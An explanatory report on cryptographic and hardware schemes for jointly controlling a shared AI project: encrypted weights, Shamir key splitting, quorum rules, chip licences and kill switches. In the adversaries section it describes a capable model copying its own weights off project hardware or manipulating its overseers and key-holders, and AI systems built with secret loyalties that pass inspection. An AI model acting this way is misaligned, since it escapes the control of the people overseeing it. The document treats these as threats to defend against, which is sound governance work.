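# Joint control of AI model weights and training runs through cryptographic keys and hardware

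## What a binding veto over an AI project would have to block

Under joint technical control, several governments or institutions share an AI project, and each holds part of what the project needs to run, such as a share of a cryptographic key. The purpose is to create a veto that still works when another member no longer cares about the agreement. The idea exists mostly in proposals, although some of the cryptography behind it dates from the 1970s.

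A binding veto over an AI project has to control the file that stores the model's weights. Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections, and a weight is the numerical strength of a connection. Training is the automated process that adjusts the weights until the model performs well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and a lighter second stage, post-training, refines the result for use. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crashed run can resume where it left off. Each checkpoint is also a working model. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and running a single copy takes only a small fraction of the chips used to train it.

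Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so the weights are a natural thing to lock up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads and is hard to gather in one place. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers. But the lock has to work the first time, because nobody can recall weights once they are out.

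### One project, nine founders

A consolidated AI project puts the most advanced development in a single organization and restricts it everywhere else. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an early version, in which one highly secure facility under an international treaty would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully train a model above a set amount of computing. It suggested Singapore as a neutral site. Some people who fear the same dangers don't want a single project. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues, dozens of companies catch up to the frontier instead, and restraint comes from "mutually assured compute destruction".

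The philosopher William MacAskill describes a shared project in unusual detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). By AGI, artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization that set up and managed the global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat's member states had votes in proportion to their use of the system, and COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose, managed it for the first 15 years.

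MacAskill's version has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US gets 52% of the votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half the data centers are in the US and the rest are in other founding countries.

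There are also two technical safeguards. The data centers have kill switches that every founder's leadership can access. The project also encrypts the model weights (scrambles them so that only a key restores them) and divides parts among the founders, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. MacAskill proposes both safeguards because the US might take full control of the data centers after creating AGI. The encryption is included only "if technically feasible", which is an important condition.

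MacAskill presents all this as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. In the footnotes to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has grown more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives might solve more of the safety problem. He also suspects that the US wouldn't accept the kill switches. The draft treaty at the end of the note omits the protections in the proposal that matter most to the eight smaller founders. It keeps the even split of computing but contains neither the kill switches nor the encrypted weights, and its rule for major decisions requires only two-thirds of the vote share, without the separate two-thirds of founders.

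The nine-founder project has nine key-holders, meaning parties whose cryptographic keys count toward a joint decision, and any six of them can authorize an act (a 6-of-9 quorum). Half the computing power is in one host state. MacAskill gives no size for the model, but if it has one trillion weights at two bytes each, the file is about 2 terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a network line of 10 gigabits per second can move it in about 27 minutes.

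### Vetoes that rest on law

The simplest veto is a rule that some body must approve. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes one for a project run solely by the US government. An act of Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority to approve or refuse the training of a large model at each new level of computing power, and the use of finished models inside the project for particular kinds of research. Riskier steps would need a supermajority. This is stronger than the precedents the paper examines. For example, the Department of Energy must respond to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's recommendations but can decline them.

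Still, the board depends on people to carry out its decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centers air-gapped (cut off from outside networks), and she notes that this rules out a remote shutdown device. Even a president's order to halt goes through a designated person on site. That may be good enough for a national project. But in the nine-founder project, the air gap that good security requires conflicts with a kill switch in Tokyo or Ottawa, which needs some connection to the data center.

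International versions are similar. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets up an Executive Council that initially consists of the US and China. Every proactive decision requires consensus, so any member can veto a proposed change. This is about as strong as a veto can be under a voting rule. A member that went ahead anyway would breach the treaty, but its machines would keep running while the other member protested.

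*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for expecting someone to go ahead anyway. It argues that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse, and that advanced AI could remove that obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. The heads of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that then pass every inspection. Or a few senior people could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in strategy, weapons design or hacking, and use it to gather power until nobody could stop them.

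If they are right, a veto resting on law is weakest when it matters most, because law works through judges, officers and technicians, the people the AI would replace. A technical veto is meant to take effect earlier, before the small group has a working model. MacAskill himself lists a drawback, which is that more parties inside a project can make its information harder to secure. If nine founders have real access, a spy can target any of nine organizations.

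### The acts a veto might cover

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares nuclear nonproliferation, research ethics boards and export controls, and concludes that vetoes work at decision points and do not restrict knowledge. Nonproliferation, for example, restricts uranium enrichment but not knowledge of uranium chemistry. An AI project has at least five such decision points.

- Starting or continuing a training run. Surprisingly, this is on neither of MacAskill's lists of major decisions. Apart from a general scaling policy that needs a supermajority, the US could launch a run on its own 52%. Hastings-Woodhouse puts more weight here: her board votes before pre-training starts, and again between pre-training and post-training, because a model may already be dangerous before anyone has finished it.
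- Copying the weights. MacAskill makes the release of weights a major decision, but a quiet copy to a second government building is no release, and only the encryption would prevent it.
- Deploying the model, which includes use inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse treats internal use as a step of its own, with further votes whenever a model is to receive new data, computing or access to other systems.
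- Changing the model's instructions. MacAskill wants joint control over the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave, so that the AI is not loyal to a single country or person. There are two ways to make such a change. Further training alters the weights themselves. A new set of written instructions, which the model receives before each conversation, leaves every weight as it was, so a lock on the weights would miss it.
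- Changing the rules, meaning the treaty and also the list of key-holders and the software that checks their approvals. A majority that can quietly replace that software can remove every other veto.

These acts differ in how much a later refusal can help. A founder that regrets approving a training run can still object next week, and the run stops with some money wasted. Consent to decrypting the weights is harder to take back. If decryption leaves an unencrypted copy on someone's server, the founders can no longer use their veto to prevent copying.

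### What "binding" means

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* also proposes that veto authority be binding in the legal sense, meaning that it should belong to a formal decision-making structure and that violations should bring automatic penalties. Penalties apply only after a violation, so a technical veto, which is meant to block the act itself, needs a definition that a security engineer could test.

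Take a party P that wants to do an act A and has not got the consent it needs. List every route around the refusal that is open to P: stealing keys, bribing staff, breaking into a chip, training a replacement model from scratch. Each route r takes some time and has some cost, which covers money but also ruined hardware and the political damage of discovery. P's bypass time within a budget C is then the time of its quickest affordable route:

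bypass time (P, A, C) = the minimum of time(r) over all routes r with cost(r) ≤ C

The veto binds P for a period T, at cost C, if this bypass time is at least T. Under this definition, a veto is binding only with respect to a particular party, act, period and cost. T has to be long enough for the others to notice and respond. MacAskill writes that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, which gives a rough guide to how long T should be.

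In the nine-founder project, if the veto is only legal and the weights are readable, the host state can copy the model in the 27 minutes the transfer takes, plus however long it takes to find a willing administrator. If the weights are properly encrypted and the host state can't get the keys, one remaining option is to train the model again, which the engineers already know how to do. If the original run took three months on all of the project's chips, retraining on half of them would take about six, assuming that speed scales with the number of chips. Retraining also gets faster as methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a host state that began eight months later would need only three months on half of the chips. Encrypting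 the weights can't delay the host state for longer than retraining takes, so a veto meant to last longer must also cover the chips and the training run.

Keys give their holders the power to stop a project, but very little power to compel action. Without a quorum of founders, the weights stay locked, but even all nine signatures cannot force the host state to supply electricity, share the profits or keep a safety team employed. Hastings-Woodhouse makes a similar distinction for political reasons. Her board can halt a model's development but has no authority over strategy after the halt, because that would concentrate too much power in a few experts.

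The two mechanisms also differ in what happens when a member does nothing. The encrypted weights stay locked unless six members approve decryption, whereas a kill switch lets the project continue unless a founder finds out that something is wrong, decides to use the switch, and acts in time. MacAskill leaves open whether one founder could use it alone. The footnotes describe a milder variant, which Forethought credits to Finnveden, a co-author of the coup report, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This is easier for the US to accept because it is a weaker veto. The American half would keep working even if the other eight founders withdrew their chips.

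### Four adversaries

Bypass time depends on who is trying, and a shared project has four kinds of opponent to plan for.

The host state has physical possession. It controls the land, the power supply and the police, it can order its own citizens to cooperate, and it could seize the data centers. But it lacks the other founders' consent. Moving MAGIC to a neutral country such as Singapore would only make that country the host state.

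Colluding insiders are people with legitimate access who work together to misuse it, such as engineers at the company that builds the model and officials who look after a founder's key. A quorum guards fairly directly against corrupt officials, since five corrupt key offices out of nine cannot decrypt anything. It offers much less protection against an engineer who works on machines where the weights are already readable.

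The outside thief could be a criminal or a rival government that wants the model without joining. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a security company's summary of a study it wrote with RAND, counts 38 routes of attack on weights and rates them against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. A thief has an advantage over a defecting member because the theft can stay secret. Once it has succeeded, the founders cannot block use of the stolen copy by refusing consent.

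The AI system is the least familiar of the four. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "loss of control" for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Hastings-Woodhouse considers how this might begin before training is complete, with a capable enough model copying its own weights off the project's hardware or manipulating the people who oversee it. Such a model would already be running on machines that hold its weights in readable form. It could also try to persuade the key-holders. She recommends that the person who carries out halt orders have no contact with the model while on duty, and the same precaution seems sensible for anyone whose signature counts toward the six.

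### Keys, signatures and hashes

A handful of cryptographic tools do the work in every design for a technical veto.

A key is a long secret number used to encrypt readable data, which makes it look like noise, and to decrypt it again. For a big file, engineers normally use a single key for both directions. It is typically 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which allows far too many possible values to try them all. The nine founders can therefore control 2 terabytes of weights by controlling a 32-byte key. MacAskill writes of giving each founder parts of the encrypted weights, but his footnote names Shamir's secret sharing, a 1979 method for dividing a secret into pieces. Dividing the key that way is far easier than dividing the model.

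Other systems use keys in pairs. The owner publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The owner can also combine a message with the private key to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that this owner signed exactly this message. Forging a signature without the private key should be practically impossible.

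A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and changing one weight out of a trillion gives a completely different hash. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) describes a software licensing scheme in which the model's owner computes the SHA-256 hash of the model files and their supporting software, then ties each user's permission to that hash, a version number and the user's identity.

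If the founders want to deploy a particular checkpoint for 30 days, the project computes its hash, and each founder that agrees signs a short statement containing the hash, the permitted use and the expiry date. The machines that will run the model hold all nine founders' public keys. They check the signatures, hash the model file, and start only if at least six signatures are valid and the file's hash matches the one in the statement. A different checkpoint would fail this check, as would the same checkpoint after a little unapproved training. A match shows only that the file is the one the founders approved, not that the model is safe.

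Decryption also raises the question of who holds the private key. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026), which deals with factories that pool confidential data, starts with the simplest arrangement, in which a trusted party creates the key pair and keeps the private half. In a project whose members don't trust each other, that party would control the project. The same paper also describes an alternative in which a set number of plants must each provide a partial decryption, and these combine into the readable result. In *HE-OFT* (2026), a method for jointly adapting AI models on private data, the private key never exists in one place, even when the parties first generate it. Each party has a share, and any group of the agreed size can decrypt, but a group one member short learns nothing about the contents.

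## Setting the quorum and the rule for deadlock

A treaty can describe who must agree in a phrase such as "two-thirds of the founders", but the software that checks signatures has to work from an access structure, which is the full list of groups of key-holders that can act. Listing only the smallest sufficient groups is enough, because adding members never removes a group's ability to act. The nine-founder project's 6-of-9 rule has 84 of these smallest groups.

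### Who can act and who can block

Under a k-of-n rule, n − k + 1 key-holders must refuse to block an action, because that leaves fewer than k willing to act. Under a 6-of-9 rule, four must refuse, so no group of three or fewer founders has a veto.

In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the United States holds 52% of the votes, enough to block any two-thirds majority. But decrypting the weights requires six of the nine founders, regardless of their voting shares, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude the US. If the US vetoed a decision to release the weights, six other founders could still decrypt them, though they would be breaking the treaty.

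The smaller founders might prefer it that way, because they could still open the weights and run the model on their half of the chips if the US walked out. The US would probably object. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a similar problem, in which states jointly set the rules that AI chips enforce. They warn that the others could collude against any major state that can't block new rules alone. For example, a majority could slow down the type of chip or model that one state mainly uses, perhaps to force a leading developer to share its technology. (They put the number of votes needed to block at n − k, which is one too few.) They expect major states to bargain for individual vetoes, but they also see an argument for leaving a powerful state without one, since a supermajority that can overrule it is some protection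 against concentrated power. States might accept that if they are unsure which of them would be overruled.

Requiring the US plus any five of the other eight comes closer to the voting rule. The US can then block alone, and any four of the others can still block together. The match isn't exact because votes follow equity, and the eight smaller founders share 15% of the equity. If they hold equal parts, the US and five others have about 61% of the votes and need more than 5 points from the other three founders or from countries that join later. The US and all eight together have 67%.

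The voting rule may also have a flaw. Outsiders can buy 23% of the equity, but companies that buy it get no votes. If companies buy all 23% and voteless equity drops out of the total, the US has 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds. The draft treaty has no separate count of founders, so the US could then make every major decision alone. Share sales do not affect a key rule that counts founders.

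Two simple designs implement "the US plus five". The first gives the US four votes and each of the other eight founders one, and requires nine votes out of twelve. The US and five others have nine votes, while the eight without the US have only eight. The second requires two approvers to agree: the US, and the bloc of eight, which decides internally by 5-of-8. Aarne and Petrie suggest this kind of collective approver as a way to give smaller states a stake. The two designs are equivalent as long as each founder acts as a unit. But if the US keeps its four votes as separate keys in four offices, the other eight founders need only one disloyal office to reach nine. In the second design, the US can set its own internal rule, such as requiring all four offices to agree.

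Some bargains can't be expressed as weighted votes. Five of the founders are the English-speaking members of the Five Eyes, an alliance that already shares intelligence, and the other four are essential to the chip supply chain. Suppose the treaty required approval from at least three of the five and at least three of the four. Two groups that each had three members from each side could both act. If one group traded a Five Eyes member for a chip-supply member of the other, each group would have only two members from one side, so neither could act. Weighted votes can't produce this result, because the trade leaves the groups' combined weight unchanged, so if both met the threshold before, at least one must still meet it. The founders would need a nested rule here as well.

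### The price of a veto

A k-of-n rule tolerates k − 1 colluders and n − k absences. These add up to n − 1, so for a fixed number of founders, tolerating more colluders means tolerating fewer absences. With nine founders, a 6-of-9 rule stops five colluders from acting on their own and lets the project continue while three founders are missing. Requiring all nine gives every founder a veto, but the project then cannot continue if even one is absent.

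To put numbers on this, suppose each key-holder responds in time with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance of reaching the quorum is

P(success) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i key-holders out of n. With p = 0.95, the project gets these results:

| Rule | Fewest who can act | Fewest who can block | Chance of success |
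|---|---|---|---|
| 9-of-9 | 9 | 1 | 63% |
| 8-of-9 | 8 | 2 | 93% |
| 7-of-9 | 7 | 3 | 99.2% |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 | 99.9% |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 | 99.997% |
| US plus five of the other eight | 6 | 1 (the US), or 4 others | 95% |

Once the US has a veto, the project stalls whenever the US is unavailable. That may be tolerable for a rare act such as decrypting a new model, but it is much worse for a permission that the founders have to renew often. With weekly renewals, a 6-of-9 quorum would get through a year without a failure about 97% of the time, while a rule requiring the US plus five others would do so only about 7% of the time.

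The independence assumption is reasonable for lost keys and officials who fall ill, but not for refusals, which usually have a common cause. Aarne and Petrie note that a state with several votes could give them to independent representatives, but would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc. Allies can put similar pressure on each other. If the Five Eyes members always acted together, and the four chip-supply states did too, each bloc would have a veto under the 6-of-9 rule, since the five can't reach six alone and the four are just enough to block. If each bloc were available with probability 0.95, the chance of success would fall from 99.9% to about 90%.

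Blocs can also make action too easy. If five of the smaller founders depended on the US for their defense and always signed when it asked, the US would control six keys and could decrypt the weights whenever it liked, under either 6-of-9 or "the US plus five". The choice of the nine countries therefore matters a great deal, and the formula doesn't account for it. The cryptography also can't distinguish a founder that refuses to sign from one that has lost its key.

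### An election lost with a key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic body for cryptographers, could not obtain the result of its own election because one trustee had permanently lost his private key. The association used Helios, an online voting system that keeps ballots encrypted until trustees jointly decrypt the tally. Three members of the election committee each held part of the key, and decryption required all three parts. The association's announcement, reposted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), explains that this rule was meant to prevent any two trustees from colluding to fix the outcome or read individual votes.

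The trustee was Moti Yung, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). The association decided to rerun the election, this time with a 2-of-3 rule. Graham Turner reported that it also promised clearer written procedures for trustees, and that Michel Abdalla would replace Yung, who had resigned. According to heise online's *Key gone*, the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much bigger risk than locking themselves out.

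With three trustees, the number of colluders a rule can tolerate and the number of absences it can tolerate add up to two. The association's original 3-of-3 rule tolerated two colluders and no absences, while the new 2-of-3 rule tolerates one of each. A reader of Schneier on Security pointed out that any two trustees can now collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. Another reader proposed 3-of-5, which tolerates two colluders, as the original did, and also two lost keys. If each trustee is available 95% of the time, the chance that enough are available is 86% for 3-of-3, 99.3% for 2-of-3 and 99.9% for 3-of-5. Adding key-holders can therefore protect against absence without weakening protection against collusion, as long as the new ones are trustworthy and don't take orders from the old ones. An association can find two more trustees more easily than an AI project can find two more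 suitable governments.

The association could ask its members to vote again, but if the nine founders lost too many keys, they might have to repeat a training run that took months. After one loss, 6-of-9 is in effect 6-of-8, and after three losses every remaining founder has a veto. A fourth loss would lock the weights permanently, unless the founders had already replaced the earlier keys.

### When the parties cannot agree

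The founders also have to choose what happens when they can't reach a quorum. Encrypted weights stay locked, but chips that are already running need a rule. Their permission to run could last until a quorum withdraws it, which favors whoever wants to continue during a deadlock, or it could expire unless a quorum renews it, which favors whoever wants to stop.

An operating license is an expiring permission that a chip checks before it works. The number of signatures the license requires also determines how many refusals will stop the chip. If any one of the nine founders can sign alone, the chip stops only when all nine refuse, but if all nine must sign, any founder can stop it alone. In general, when a license needs k signatures from n possible signers, stopping the chip takes n − k + 1 refusals, the same blocking number as before.

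Aarne and Petrie suggest the single-signature version as a safeguard against abuse. If a license from any one of several major states is enough to keep chips running, those states would all have to agree before anyone's chips were shut down. This would protect a company or a small country from a hostile government. It would not work as a veto in the nine-founder project, because the host state could license its own half of the chips.

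### Rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie's most detailed scheme separates the power to change the rules from the power to keep the chips running. It relies on a guarantee processor, a proposed auditable unit beside each AI chip that would check the chip's work against agreed rules. The manufacturer would build the public keys of a few approvers, likely major states or groups of states, into the processor, which would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them. Each set of rules would have an expiry date, for example three months ahead, and the chip would lock down if the owner had not installed a newer set by then.

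Without the expiry date, owners would have no reason to accept stricter rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), another report in the same series, notes that they could choose not to install an update they disliked. This favors shorter lifetimes, so that new rules take effect sooner. Aarne and Petrie suggest perhaps one month for the earliest versions, which will need frequent fixes, then longer periods once the software is stable. If AI development sped up a lot, the periods might have to shrink again.

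Requiring every approver's signature makes it hard for one faction to write rules for its own benefit, but it also makes it hard to tighten the rules. A new restriction passes only if every approver considers the risk serious enough, so the least worried approver effectively decides when the rules tighten. Adding approvers tends to make this worse, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high tolerance for risk and takes longer to negotiate.

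Expiry adds a second danger. One approver could refuse to sign anything until the rules expired and the chips locked down for everyone, and that threat would give it great power to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current rules. If all nine founders were approvers, one could still block any change to the rules, but five would have to refuse an extension before the chips locked down. With only three approvers, any two could threaten a shutdown to make demands on the third.

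A single dissenting founder can therefore preserve the existing rules but can't halt the work they allow. Even five dissenters have to wait for the rules to expire. If the three-month training run assumed in the earlier example started just after a three-month set of rules took effect, it would be finishing as the rules expired, so a refusal to renew them would come too late.

### Secret extensions

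The extension rule has its own loophole. Suppose an extension needs only one approver's signature, and all the approvers agree on stricter rules after discovering a new risk. One of them signs the new rules in public, then secretly signs an extension of the old ones and installs it in some of its data centers. Aarne and Petrie point out that the chips there could not detect that newer rules existed.

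Their simplest remedy is to require more signatures for an extension. If an extension needed signatures from five of the nine founders, five of them would have to sign the new rules openly and break them together. But raising the number makes it easier for a minority to block an honest extension, which brings back the danger of a forced shutdown.

Chips could also report which version of the rules they are running and have protection against reverting to an older one. That would expose cheating at a known data center, but an owner could claim that a shipment of chips had gone missing and then run them on the old rules in a hidden facility. Another idea is to put each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and be unable to sign two conflicting documents. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, and until somebody works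 them out, the number of signatures required has to be the main safeguard.

### Accepting the veto

They also consider leaving out the extension rule and treating each approver's power over the whole industry as an advantage. AI development would then continue only with the consent of every major party, which they think could be justified because the consequences would be global and possibly existential. The argument seems strong for a training run that could produce a far more capable model, where a month's delay may do less harm than a mistake, but it is harder to make for a service that hospitals or power companies already depend on.

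Aarne and Petrie propose separating the chips used for research from those that serve finished models. The veto would cover the research chips, while the others could fall back on a baseline ruleset. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an earlier part of the series, defines this as a simple, fairly restrictive set of rules that a chip reverts to when its license or full rules expire. A deadlock would then stop new research without cutting off existing users. This should also make a threat to refuse more believable, since the refusing country wouldn't be shutting down its own hospitals' software.

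A baseline might allow any computation on a small enough cluster of chips with slow enough connections to the outside. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because no later majority could take these uses away. The baseline could also permanently permit work that the authorities had already approved, such as running a model they had confirmed to be safe. The founders should be wary of this second option, because approval of a model could never be withdrawn.

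A generous baseline might make a separate extension rule unnecessary, since a lapse would do less damage. States might also be more willing to give up individual vetoes if they could fall back on the baseline whenever they lost a vote. Aarne and Petrie doubt that the baseline would satisfy major states for long, because it would shut them out of frontier research. They also consider a baseline too difficult for early versions of the technology, so their basic design locks the chip completely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a simpler fallback that slows the chip down and that nobody can revoke. However, the approvers couldn't fix a security flaw in this fallback without the users' cooperation.

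Another possibility is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Owners would install updates voluntarily, because each one would give them more freedom, and a deadlock would leave the stricter rules in place. Aarne and Petrie imagine using this after a serious AI incident: the first chips would block all large workloads, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. But the approvers couldn't tighten the size limit later, and better methods might eventually make even small workloads dangerous.

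### All machines or none

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a blunter proposal in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025). He wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that needed three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. If any body withheld its signature, the hardware would stop.

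The three bodies would in effect sign a weekly statement that AI hardware may run, without naming a device, and every machine would accept the same statement. Anyone could copy the signatures once they were public, so nobody could authorize one data center and leave another out. Buterin considers armed forces the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt them from ordinary safety laws. A shared signature would make such an exemption hard to arrange. He also hopes the inconvenience of weekly authorization will discourage anyone from extending the scheme to home computers.

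He adds that the hardware could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. This would be a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved. The requirement would do much to solve Aarne and Petrie's problem of secret extensions, because the chips would reject any permission that had not been made public.

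Because Buterin's signatures would keep either all the chips running or none, no one could single out an offender. The licenses for individual devices that Aarne and Petrie discuss would, by contrast, let authorities switch off chips that an owner had reported missing. In the nine-founder project, the smaller founders could stop the American data centers only by stopping their own. They would have little reason to misuse that power, but they might also hesitate too long when they had a good reason to use it.

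His weekly period suits stopping a training run much better than a three-month one, because a refusal would take effect within seven days unless the signers had approved several weeks in advance. But a 3-of-3 rule that must succeed 52 times a year is very fragile. Even if each body had a 99.9% chance of signing on time each week, the chance of at least one missed week in a year would be about 14%. The same rule voided the cryptographers' election, so one lost key could stop the world's AI data centers until engineers found a way to replace it. Requiring only two of the three signatures would remove that weakness, but then no body could order a pause alone. Asianet Newsable reported that Buterin again recommended a pause button in December 2025, after US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centers.

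## Splitting a key among several parties

In his footnote, MacAskill names Shamir's secret sharing, a method devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. It divides a secret number among n people so that any k of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. The founders can use it to enforce a quorum mathematically instead of through a treaty clause.

### Three shares of the number 5

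Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person dividing it, known as the dealer, takes a straight line that has the value 5 at x = 0 and picks a random slope, here 3:

f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts, so 20 becomes 3. The first person gets the value at x = 1, which is 8. The second gets 11 and the third gets 14. Two points determine a line, so the first two people can work out that the line rises by 3 per step. They then go back one step from 8 to reach 5. The other pairs can do the same.

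One point reveals nothing about the secret. The first person knows that the line has the value 8 at x = 1, but every possible secret from 0 to 16 fits this with exactly one slope. A secret of 0 needs a slope of 8, and a secret of 12 needs a slope of 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17. The dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and a faster computer can't narrow them down. Most cryptography, by contrast, depends on some problem being too hard to solve.

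A larger quorum needs a curve in place of the line. For the 6-of-9 project, the dealer uses

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵ (modulo p)

where s is the key, the five other coefficients are random, and p is a prime number larger than any possible key. Founder i receives f(i), which is about as long as the key itself. Six points determine this curve and five don't. Any six founders can compute the key as a weighted sum of their shares:

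s = Σ λᵢ · f(i), with λᵢ = the product of j / (j − i) over the other founders j in the group

For the first two people in the small example, the weights λ are 2 and −1, which gives 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. The weights depend only on which people take part.

The dealer can also nest one rule inside another. To require the US plus any five of the other eight founders, the dealer gives the US a random number a and splits s − a among the eight with a 5-of-8 rule.

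### A key that nobody has seen

The dealer knows the secret and could keep a copy. The remedy is for everyone to act as a dealer. Each person invents a secret and a line, sends one point to each of the others, and then adds up the points received:

| Dealer and line | Point for person 1 | Point for person 2 | Point for person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1: 2 + 4x | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Person 2: 9 + 15x | 7 | 5 | 3 |
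| Person 3: 11 + x | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Sum, modulo 17 | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The three lines add up to 5 + 3x, so the sums are the same three shares as before, but this time nobody has seen the 5.

A dishonest participant could send somebody a wrong point, and the error might go unnoticed until the founders needed the key. Verifiable secret sharing guards against this. In the single-dealer example, the dealer also publishes 13⁵ and 13³ modulo 103, which are 81 and 34. The person with share 8 calculates 13⁸, which is 76, and checks that it matches 81 × 34, which is also 76 modulo 103. A false share of 9 would give 61 and fail the check. With numbers of realistic size, recovering the exponent 5 from 81 should be infeasible. The shares alone hide the secret unconditionally, but the published values hide it only while that problem stays hard.

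The last participant could also cheat by waiting for the others' published values and choosing its own to cancel them out. PedPop, a method for generating keys jointly, blocks this by making each participant prove that it knows the secret behind its published value. The original paper on FROST, the signature protocol described below, introduced the method, and cryptographers named it later (Komlo and Crites 2022, *FROST*, conference talk).

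The computation these methods require is manageable for nine governments. Shoup (2025) describes a deliberately simple scheme for distributing encrypted shares that anyone can check. He considers its speed acceptable for up to about 13 parties, provided they generate or redistribute keys only occasionally.

### Refreshing shares and replacing members

A spy who steals one founder's share each year would have a quorum in six years. To prevent this, the founders can refresh their shares by jointly dealing out shares of zero, which each founder adds to the share they already hold. In the small example, the line 6x gives the points 6, 12 and 1, so the shares change from 8, 11 and 14 to 14, 6 and 15, but the secret is still 5. A thief who combines the first person's old share with the second person's new one gets 2 × 8 − 6 = 10 instead of 5.

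But the old shares 8 and 11 still give 5. Refreshing works only if the holders delete their old shares, and nobody can prove that they have deleted a number. If six founders archive their old shares, anyone who collects all six can recover the key, however often the founders refresh.

Replacing a member has the same weakness. Six current holders each split their own share among the new membership, and the new members combine the pieces using the weights λ. This lets the founders change k and n without changing the public key, so the chips that check signatures need no update. They can also restore a lost share if six working shares remain. But if the founders move from 6-of-9 to a stricter 7-of-10, any six who kept their old shares can still use the key by themselves. Any six can also reshare the key among themselves and exclude the other three.

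Revoking the old shares requires a new key. For signatures, the chips must stop accepting the old public key. For encrypted weights, the founders must encrypt the file again with the new key and destroy every copy of the old version, which is as hard to prove as deleting a share.

### Using a key without assembling it

The simplest way to use a split key is to rebuild it. Six founders send their shares to one machine, which computes s. Whoever controls that machine can then keep s and use it again without asking the founders. Threshold cryptography avoids this by letting the parties sign and decrypt "without ever reconstructing the keys", according to the program for ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026) session.

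The ElGamal system, from the 1980s, gives a fairly simple example of threshold decryption. The public key is g^s, where g is a fixed public number. To encrypt a message, the sender picks a random r, multiplies the message by the mask g^(rs), and sends the masked message with g^r. Anyone who knows s can compute the mask and divide it out. When the key is split, founder i raises g^r to the power of its share and sends the answer to whoever is combining the results. Six such answers, weighted by λ, produce the mask without any founder revealing its share.

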